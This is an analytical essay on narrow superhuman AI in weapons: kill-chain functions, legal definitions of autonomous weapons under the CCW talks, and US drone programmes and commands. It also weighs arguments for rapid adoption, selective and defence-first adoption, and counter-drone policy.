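# Narrow Superhuman AI in Weapons under Human Command, and Whether Defences Can Keep Pace

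## What narrow superhuman AI is and what human command of a weapon means

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does one kind of task and cannot do others. Armed forces use it in many parts of an attack. Some programs search drone video for vehicles, some keep a camera on a moving target, and some steer a drone through its last few hundred metres after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. Machines already outperform the best people at a few such tasks, or look likely to, while soldiers still give the orders. Governments disagree about whether to build such human-commanded weapons quickly, build them selectively, or limit them by treaty.

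### Narrow and superhuman

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the usual example of narrow AI, AlphaGo, which could beat the world's best players of the board game Go but could not do anything else. Horowitz put such programs at one end of a continuum, with a hypothetical superintelligence at the other. The language models that companies offer to armies for drafting briefings sit somewhere in between.

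"Superhuman" means better than the best human performers on a stated task under stated conditions. People tend to leave out the conditions, which can decide whether a weapon qualifies. For example, a guidance program might hit a moving lorry on six attempts out of ten, while a first-rate pilot with a clean video link hits it on eight. If the link is jammed, the pilot hits nothing and the program still hits six, so its maker can truthfully advertise it as better than any human.

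Real products can cause this confusion. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a "last mile" module sold by the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, which promises precise targeting even after the link has failed or while the target is moving. That is mostly a promise that the module will work where a remote pilot cannot, and it doesn't establish which of them flies better in good conditions. The paper also describes Centaur, an air-combat program from the German firm Helsing that flew a Gripen-E fighter against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot. Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its score through trial and error, and says it can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. That figure measures practice; showing that Centaur is superhuman would require a record of its results against very good pilots, including the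 rules they fought under.

### The kill chain

Soldiers call the steps of an attack a kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, strike, and check the result. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses a common military version of the list (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and argues that autonomy belongs to particular functions of a weapon, so calling a whole vehicle "autonomous" hides which of its functions are autonomous. Calling a whole weapon "superhuman" likewise hides which functions it performs better than a human.

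Take a brigade that wants to stop ammunition reaching a village the enemy holds. A reconnaissance drone films the road at night.

The first step is finding targets, where software goes through the video and flags anything shaped like a vehicle. Machines can handle more footage than people because a program can watch hundreds of feeds without getting tired, and the US military started Project Maven to automate this sort of work on drone footage. US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the operation against Iran in early 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to reach that pace. The figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were the right ones.

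Then someone or something has to identify the vehicle. Lundgren and Wood think machines are generally more reliable at recognising platforms, such as a type of tank, than at working out whether a person is a combatant. A lorry falls between the two, because armies and civilian businesses drive the same models. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, gives a similar case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A tank or a warship is a military object by its nature, but a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, and may have gone back to civilian use before the weapon arrives. The bus looks the same either way, so better image recognition would not help much.

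Tracking is easier to hand over to software, which keeps following the lorry as it passes behind trees. If a person has already identified the lorry, Lundgren and Wood regard this as far less fraught than letting a machine find it.

Deciding whether to strike raises questions of both law and military purpose. International humanitarian law, the law that governs fighting, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must make these judgements themselves and cannot delegate them to a machine. They also have to judge whether the lorry is worth hitting. It may not be if the brigade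 plans to withdraw at dawn or if the strike would reveal the drone team's position.

Software does play a part in this step. Wood and colleagues describe Israel's Lavender system as scoring individuals by their phone, messaging and social media patterns and flagging those with the highest scores for possible attack. But it is hard to see what "superhuman" could mean for the decision as a whole. Unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, a proportionality judgement has no established correct answer against which anyone could check both the officer and the machine.

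Machines again have advantages over people during the strike itself. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a weapon through its last stretch to a target already chosen, reacts faster than a pilot and needs no radio. Software can do only part of the work of checking the result. A program can compare images from before and after and report a burnt-out lorry, but the people who ordered the attack have to judge whether the village is now short of ammunition.

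Making one step in a chain superhuman may help little if another step is weak. In a hypothetical example, identification is right 70% of the time and guidance hits whatever it aims at 95% of the time. Out of 100 attacks, about 66 destroy the right vehicle and 28 or 29 destroy a wrong one. Raising guidance to 99%, well beyond any human pilot, increases the number of right vehicles destroyed to 69, but also increases the number of wrong ones to about 30. If guidance stays at 95% and identification improves to 90%, the attacks destroy 85 or 86 right vehicles and fewer than ten wrong ones.

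### Autonomous weapons under human orders

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons and the ICRC both use similar definitions. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is. The ICRC includes landmines, which need no AI, but excludes software that recommends targets, such as Lavender, because a person still has to order the strike. It also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen.

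If a drone operator marks a lorry on a screen and the software flies the drone into it, the operator has selected the target. If the operator sends a drone, possibly the same one, to search the road and attack the first vehicle that fits a stored profile, the drone is working as an autonomous weapon.

Governments have argued over this boundary in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Their expert group provisionally agreed, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Shortly before the group finished its work on 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can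 do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself would therefore presumably count even when a pilot approves every shot. The second distinguished a group of targets that the attackers identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class stays inside the definition.

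According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch reported that the group adopted all this by consensus, along with a requirement for human control and judgement. Anews reported that governments then met in November and gave the group two more years, without settling whether the result will be binding.

Lundgren and Wood object that this broad definition covers everything from landmines to missile interceptors, and that read literally it could even cover a chatbot that picks people to argue with online. Stricter definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suggest keeping the broad definition as a base and specifying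 each time which functions are autonomous, whether the weapon is used against people or objects, and how much freedom it has. This seems right, and it means that calling a weapon "autonomous" does little to settle whether it is acceptable.

Human command means that people decide the aims, targets or limits of an attack and are accountable for it, even if a machine carries it out. With a person in the loop, someone approves each attack. With a person on the loop, the machine begins attacks while a person watches and can stop them; the US definition counts such weapons as autonomous. People can also set limits beforehand and then release the weapon. The Geneva text lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon may make on its own.

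An order of this last kind might allow at most two attacks, only on armoured vehicles, along a particular four-kilometre stretch of road between two and three in the morning. The commander who gives it does not know which vehicles the weapon will hit, or exactly when. The weapon can therefore be autonomous in attack while still acting on a human order. But the commander has to judge in advance every strike the order makes possible, across the whole area and the whole hour, rather than just one strike. The ICRC considers this feasible only under strict constraints. Fewer things could go wrong if the order covered ten minutes instead of an hour, and far more could if it also allowed attacks on lorries.

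It can be hard to tell from outside which form of control, if any, a weapon was under. Homeland Security Newswire relays a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, which surfaced in June 2026, that ten drones cut off from their communications link had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. A month later a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreck contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself throughout. The missing antenna is decent evidence that nobody could have approved or stopped the attack after launch, but weaker evidence that the drone chose the target, because a drone flying to a spot somebody had picked before take-off wouldn't need an antenna either.

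### What older automatic defences did, and what learning adds

Militaries have used machines that fire faster than people can think for decades. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and shoots by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects radar to interceptor missiles and has settings that run from manual to fully automatic. The Patriot air defence system gives its crews a similar choice on land. These systems have automatic modes because an incoming missile can leave the crew too little time to confer. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last kilometre and a half to a ship in five seconds.

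These systems have had superhuman reaction times for decades, and for a long time they caused comparatively little alarm. This is partly because, according to the ICRC, armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can cancel an attack (mines are the large exception). Over open sea, very few harmless objects fly at a ship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound, so engineers could define a threat by its speed, heading and distance on radar, and the rule would be roughly right.

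Nobody can write such a rule for a lorry half hidden under trees. Machine learning instead trains a program on examples until it picks out the pattern itself, which extends automatic attack from the sky above a warship to roads and treelines. Some older weapons could already search for targets on the ground. Israel's Harpy, for example, homes in on the signals that radars transmit. Learned systems can go after things that give off no signal.

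How well they do it depends on their training examples. The makers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile say that it can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency, after training on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames, played as film, would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon that will kill the people inside a vehicle. Their doubt is fair, but the comparison probably understates how much information the data holds. Neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, so 800,000 stills chosen for variety could hold far more information than the same number of film frames. To judge whether the training is enough, one would need to know how often the missile picks the wrong target, and against what background.

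Learning also makes a program harder to check. An engineer can read a rule about speed and heading and see where it will fail, but a trained network has no such rule to read, so its users have to rely on testing. Most of these programs stay fixed once training ends. A weapon that kept learning in the field could drift away from what its testers had approved, and Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon would almost certainly be unlawful to use. The Geneva text would likewise have states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

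### Where the disagreement lies

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other. A race can start even between states that only want to be safe, because steps that protect one may threaten the other. This problem is called the security dilemma.

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to counter a given amount of spending on attack. If it takes three million dollars of interceptors to stop one million dollars of drones, the balance favours the attacker. The balance can shift with who holds a weapon and how they use it. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but helped to produce the trench stalemate of the First World War when both sides did.

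Some people want their own country to build narrow superhuman weapons quickly, before its rivals do. Others would build selectively, starting with defences. Still others want binding international limits. All three groups can accept the definitions above and still disagree on six questions. Does better-than-human performance in tests carry over to combat? Do human orders still govern a weapon that acts faster than people? Do costs and quantities favour attack or defence? Have defences kept pace in practice? Does competition in these weapons make war more likely? Could states agree on limits and check each other's compliance?

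## The case for building such weapons quickly

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wants American forces to have very large numbers of cheap drones and other autonomous systems soon. Many drone makers in the United States and Ukraine agree. Much of the reasoning goes back to Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary and vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and which made its final report in 2021. Supporters rely mainly on five arguments. These don't all favour the same weapons, and the one about sparing civilians may favour going slowly.

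### A rival will build them anyway

Supporters argue that China and Russia are building AI weapons and would continue even if they signed a ban. An army without such weapons would do badly against one that had them, they say, so the United States should build its own now. Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019) reported that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said the country must examine military AI, including autonomous operations, "in light of the choices being made by our strategic competitors". The commission's final report urged the government to reject a global ban because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021).

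The evidence that rivals are building such weapons is uneven. For China, it consists mostly of a display and remarks by American officials, both of which the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed from a New York Times report. China showed models of drones that could fly into battle alongside fighter jets, and the Pentagon concluded that the American programme was behind. Two US officials said that China was also developing systems to let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human involvement. This is not proof that any Chinese unit has such a swarm. It is hard to judge from a display how well the software works, and officials who want a bigger drone budget have some reason to describe China as ahead. The claim that China could out-produce the United States is easier to believe, because it is based on factories that already exist.

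Russia is using its drones in a war, so there is wreckage to examine. Its Lancet, a drone that circles over an area before diving, originally had a human pilot. The same American officials say it can now choose its own targets. But UNIAN also describes the new equipment as autonomous guidance, which might only mean steering to a target an operator has picked. The Zaporizhzhia drone is better evidence that Russia has fielded weapons that fly without a pilot, though not that they choose their own targets.

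Even if the premise is true, officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington, which creates a security dilemma. After the Chinese display, the US military pressed its contractors to hurry, and the Californian firm Anduril started producing AI drones three months ahead of schedule. In a 2019 response to Work, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that only new international law could deal with the dangers. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that none of the 29 states and quasi-states then endorsing a ban was a major military power.

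If a rival is building these weapons, that is a good reason for the United States not to give them up alone, but a weaker reason to copy whatever the rival builds. An army that expects to face drone swarms needs something that can stop them, which may be a different kind of machine.

### Superiority deters

A government that expects to lose a war is less likely to start one. If the army that finds and strikes targets fastest usually wins, the country that leads in military AI should have to fight less often.

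Robert Work developed the military half of this argument in the 2010s through the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead over China and Russia. In *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, he called "algorithmic warfare" the next logical step in linking sensors, commanders and weapons, and thought it might have "revolutionary" results in battle. The United States tried something like this in its war with Iran, using a platform from the software company Palantir. According to a senior Pentagon official, whose account UNIAN relayed, an operator marks a row of lorries on a satellite image, and within seconds the software proposes a weapon, calculates the fuel and munitions needed, estimates the cost and drafts a plan for the strike. An enemy whose staff officers need an hour for the same task would be at a serious disadvantage.

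Hegseth put the aim more bluntly on 5 December 2026, when he asked Congress for money so that American troops "never enter a fair fight", as Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported.

One worry is that building these weapons quickly could start the war that military superiority was supposed to prevent. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that over-eager adoption could put systems that cannot grasp context in the hands of people who don't know how those systems fail. It gives the example of a navy using an uncrewed boat to deceive an opponent in the South China Sea, where a misunderstanding could escalate.

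Another worry is that the lead may not last. Hegseth himself credits cheap computing and commercial manufacturing with spreading low-cost precision strike, and rivals can buy those too. Supporters reply that the lead comes from adapting quickly rather than from having the best drone this year. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

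This deals fairly well with copying, but it makes deterrence harder. A rival cannot see how fast another army rewrites its software as easily as it can count missiles on parade, so it might underestimate that army and attack. Constant revision also gives crews less time to learn how each version fails, which was CSET's original concern.

### Jamming cuts the pilot's link

Defenders often put their jammers close to whatever they are protecting, so a pilot may lose the radio link on the final approach. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will move 250 metres in that time, and a drone that nobody can steer will miss it. The weapon therefore has to be able to finish the attack without a pilot.

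Drone makers use this argument in their advertising, as TAF Drones does for its "last mile" module. According to Military Times, the Californian company Neros says its Archer AI drone can fly itself to "an operator-selected target" and calls this ability critical where communications fail.

Taken strictly, the argument supports only terminal guidance, and a drone that just completes the dive is not an autonomous weapon. Supporters of greater autonomy can answer that jamming may begin long before the pilot sees a target, and the drone must then search for one by itself or abandon the mission.

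Radio jamming is a real problem, but autonomy is not the only way around it. Both armies in Ukraine control some drones through fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, although the cable adds weight and can snag. Searching for a target autonomously is also harder than completing the final dive onto one. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said that technology for flying with little or no human intervention had not yet lived up to its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. The strength of the jamming argument depends on how often guided drones hit their intended targets at the front.

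### Machines spare one's own soldiers

Commanders have a duty not to risk their soldiers' lives needlessly, so if a machine can do a dangerous job well enough, they should send it instead of a soldier.

Supporters of building such weapons quickly usually cite Ukraine. It had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia and turned to cheap drones, which now account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties and let Ukraine strike without risking aircrews, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The US Army also hopes to use autonomous systems for jobs other than attack. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up work on autonomous systems for breaching, reconnaissance and resupply by boat, along with combat vehicles and long-range fires, the National Law Review reported. Breaching, which means opening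 a path through mines and obstacles, often under fire, is among the most dangerous work that army engineers do, and a machine can do it without selecting anybody to kill.

The 70% figure also shows how dangerous drones are to the soldiers they target. Once both armies have them, troops near the front may be in more danger than before. Supporters would say that soldiers whose own side has no drones are even worse off. This seems right, but the force-protection argument then depends on the rivalry argument. Most of the protection comes from distance, which ordinary remote-controlled drones already provide. AI adds protection mainly where it lets fewer operators do the work from further back.

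### Precise machines can spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known humanitarian case. Soldiers who are frightened, exhausted or angry about a friend's death sometimes kill civilians. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has better evidence about the target. Arkin doesn't expect machines to be perfect, but he argues that using them would save innocent people if they made fewer unlawful mistakes than soldiers do.

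The final report of the commission (NSCAI) took up this argument, saying that AI weapons could, "if properly designed, tested, and used", reduce accidental attacks and civilian deaths, and leave records for checking what operators and commanders decided. Work was also careful, calling it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", as Dastin and Dave quote him in *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*.

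A critique in Just Security argues that the moral imperative may instead be to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly, because software has no moral or legal agency and surveys suggest that most people don't want an algorithm to decide who dies. Defenders of American policy answer that people remain responsible under existing rules. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that US regulations already supply the limits that the UN General Assembly has asked for. Work's own guidelines, CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), cite an agreement among states that human responsibility for the use of force "must be retained".

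These replies are about who is responsible for a mistake, and they don't show that machines make fewer mistakes. Arkin's argument is strongest where soldiers kill the wrong people out of fear or rage. It is much weaker where the target is hard to identify, as with a bus that may be carrying troops.

Building such weapons quickly also makes it harder to ensure that they are precise. Arkin has supported a moratorium until they can meet the required standard, and the commission made testing a condition. Hegseth intends to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat would produce realistic data, but an army that relies on it to measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target will hit some wrong targets in the process.

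### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's largest attempt to buy small drones quickly is the Drone Dominance programme, which it launched in December 2025 with plans to spend $1 billion. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027, mostly one-way attack drones, which works out to an average of at most about $5,000 each.

Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly their drones, and higher scores bring larger orders. The first, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. In the second, at Fort Carson in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon then planned to buy about 60,000 more, including 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief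 executive who chaired the AI commission, founded Perennial Autonomy in 2023.

Drone Dominance is better evidence that the United States can order cheap weapons quickly than that it has superhuman ones. Officials said all 11 models in the long-distance trial reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had managed 10. These figures suggest fast progress, although they compare models in one trial with individual drones in another. Range also doesn't measure whether a drone hits the right vehicle, and many of these drones need not contain much AI.

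### Project Agincourt and the proposed command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. A memorandum issued the same day created Project Agincourt to prepare for the command by 1 October 2027. Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415, in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army.

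Owen West, who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project. Under the memorandum, their office is to plan the command, recommend where the forces should invest, and test a way of buying weapons that puts operators in direct contact with manufacturers. The army, navy and air force appear likely to keep most of the purchasing money, according to the National Law Review.

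West and Strasiser set nearer deadlines in a further memo on 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They wanted instructions sent to the forces, and orders on robotics careers sent to the services, by 4 December. Talks with Congress about the command's legal powers are due by 31 December, and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

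Congress had not settled the defence authorisation act for 2027 by 5 December, so no provision on the command is final. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would allow the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line but would not require it to, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* noted. The House committee's version has no equivalent, and the committee's chair has signalled doubts about the plan, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. President Trump could probably establish the command without a new law, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need one, and the Senate would have to confirm the commander.

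Some of the opposition to a single drone command comes from people who want more drones. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, told Defense One that putting a distant, centralised command in charge of every service's drone operations would be "a very bad idea", as The Daily Beast reported in *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*. He thinks an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services would work better. Drone units have to work closely with the troops around them, and Ukraine's example, which Hegseth cites, seems to support Cancian's view at least as well as Hegseth's.

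Money may be the larger obstacle. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the previous $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). The administration put nearly all of the request, including the money to start the command, into a separate spending bill that could pass the Senate with a simple majority. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this bill would probably not pass, Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported. The Senate's ordinary defence spending bill offers the group an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This would still be a very large increase on 2026, but only about a twentieth of the request.

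## The case for building selectively, with defences first

Some people accept that rivals are building AI weapons but still think Hegseth's approach is the wrong response. One argument is that armed forces should adopt AI carefully, under rules of their own, and that talk of an arms race encourages mistakes. Another is that effort should go first to systems that protect people, such as drones that shoot down other drones. Not everyone makes both arguments. Paul Scharre argues for careful adoption but doesn't confine it to defences, and Vitalik Buterin argues for putting defence first but has written little about armies.

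### A contest over adoption

Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that working out how to use a military technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version.

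Scharre (2026) gives a further reason to think this. The United States once had a long lead in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but he doesn't expect it to have one in drones and AI, because small states and armed groups can get them too. If everybody can buy roughly the same parts, the advantage should go to whoever organises best around them. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* similarly concludes that the real test for the US Air Force is integration rather than invention.

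Scharre agrees with Hegseth that the Pentagon should move faster. But in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) he blames the delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, and says it is a fallacy to blame ethical worries. He thinks armies have a practical need for rules because commanders want weapons to work as intended. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although people were in the loop both times. After the second incident, poor control over Patriot led the US military to effectively take it offline for the rest of the invasion.

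### Whether this is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires rival states to raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is 4 or 5% a year after inflation, while growth in a race is above 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. If the Pentagon had doubled that sum in a year, its total spending would have grown by only about 0.7%.

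Jake Steckler, a former army aviation officer at the research organisation GovAI, gives more recent figures in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He puts US defence appropriations at roughly $1 trillion for 2026 and the president's request for 2027 at $1.5 trillion. An increase of about 50% would be far above Wallace's threshold. The $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would alone be 3.6% of the 2027 total.

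But Congress seems unlikely to approve all of this, and the $3 billion for the group in the Senate's ordinary spending bill is about 0.3% of a trillion-dollar budget. Wallace's definition also requires a rival's spending to surge, which cannot be judged from American figures. Scharre's conclusion may still be right, but the spending argument for it is weaker than it was in 2021.

He accepts that states are competing, but prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, and agrees that arming can be rational even when a rival will arm in reply. He worries that the word "race" will lead people to skip tests because they believe they are in one. CNAS (2019) described this as a greater danger to each country than falling behind. It is also hard to know who is behind because, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out, carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story.

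Scharre's example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 American servicemembers. No foreign rival was pressing the developers, and the programme manager blamed a funding deadline. The case therefore shows that rushed testing can kill people, but not that arms races lead to rushed testing. More direct evidence comes from 2026. War on the Rocks reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A month earlier, the Pentagon had raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their products.

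### Eight bottlenecks

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2026, Steckler attributes slow adoption to eight bottlenecks: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Autonomous drones are the main example.

Replicator, a programme that the Biden administration launched in 2023, shows how bureaucracy can hold back a weapons programme. The Pentagon wanted several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had received only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had done badly in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget of its own, so the money came through the army, navy and air force, which insisted on using their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. Two officials who worked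 on the programme told Steckler that such hurdles largely explained the result.

The army had trouble with culture and integration when it paired Apache attack helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Already busy helicopter crews had to work with it from the cockpit. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The army nevertheless kept the pairing from 2014 until 2025, and named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with it. Drone Dominance could run into the same trouble if nobody asks the units what they need.

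Industrial capacity may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and a factory worker in the United States earns about ten times as much as one in Ukraine. Building drones in America seems likely to cost five or ten times as much as in Ukraine, a serious handicap in a war that uses up thousands of drones a day. Drone Dominance plans to pay at most about $5,000 a drone on average, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Those prices are hard to reconcile with one manufacturer's claim that building drones in America was "literally 100 times more expensive".

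Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, much as Pearl Harbor did. But war would not quickly create a battery industry or give units several years to learn how to fight with new machines. This supports the case for starting to build now, but it also suggests that a large order of drones is a poor measure of readiness.

Steckler wants to modernise two of the bottlenecks, testing and human oversight of decisions to use force, rather than remove them. In May 2025 the Pentagon instead ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its testing office and 80% to the budget. Ukraine has shortened its approval of new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and a soldier there told Steckler that if something goes wrong with one, "we simply stop using it". That works for cheap drones with human pilots, but it would be a bad approach for autonomous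 weapons, because soldiers might discover that one attacks the wrong vehicles only after it had done so.

Most of this evidence is case histories and interviews. Steckler also gives a counterexample. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a one-way attack drone it reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. American forces were using it in combat within a year. So the system can move quickly, at least when the design already exists and the contractor is small.

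### Defensive acceleration

Steckler thinks complete autonomy can save lives in some tasks, especially defensive ones such as stopping a missile headed for a city. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a much broader argument for favouring defence. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023 and restated it in *d/acc* (2025).

Buterin believes that technology has done far more good than harm, so delaying it means losing large benefits. He also thinks general restraint is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. But technologies differ in whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them, and societies can choose to speed up the protective ones. Writers in the effective altruism movement had earlier proposed a similar approach, called differential technology development.

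Buterin expects better defences to bring political benefits as well as fewer deaths. People need a powerful protector where attack is easy, and may then be unable to remove that protector, but they can do without one where defence is easy. One of his examples is Switzerland. According to ZN.UA's *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword*, its mountains made it far easier to defend than to conquer, so it never needed a strong central government. He therefore wants decentralised defences that keep people safe whether or not good people are in charge.

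This makes him an awkward ally for defence ministries. He wrote in 2023 that enthusiasm for military technology seems to require believing that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in future. In 2025 he pointed out that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from AI safety rules. He counts missile shields such as Israel's Iron Dome as defensive, but thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more attention than it gets. His examples include Starlink, the satellite service that helped keep Ukraine online.

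The idea is still fairly easy to apply to air defence. Suppose a town expects an attack by Shahed-type drones at night. A crew launches a small interceptor drone, guides it towards one of them using radar, and lets its software handle the last few seconds. The target has nobody on board and is flying over the defender's own territory, and few harmless things look or move like it. Nobody has to work out whether a person is a combatant or whether a bus is carrying troops. If the software makes a mistake, it usually wastes one interceptor. Falling wreckage can kill people, and the Patriot incidents involved crewed aircraft, but narrow AI seems better suited to this job than to hunting lorries.

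Interceptors fit less well with Buterin's wish for decentralisation. Local crews can fly them, but they generally need a national radar network and a central command to know where to look and which aircraft are their own. The proposal also depends on interceptors hitting often enough, at a low enough price, to be worth buying.

### Counter-drone policy in the United States and Europe

Hegseth has tried to speed up defences as well as attack drones. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memorandum on counter-drone equipment, according to ExecutiveGov. It addresses delays in getting permission to operate equipment and connect it to military networks, in getting access to radio frequencies, and in safety and legal reviews. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for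 the same use unless a change creates new risk. Officials had 30 days to set up a single process for operating and network approvals, meant to clear tested systems in days or weeks.

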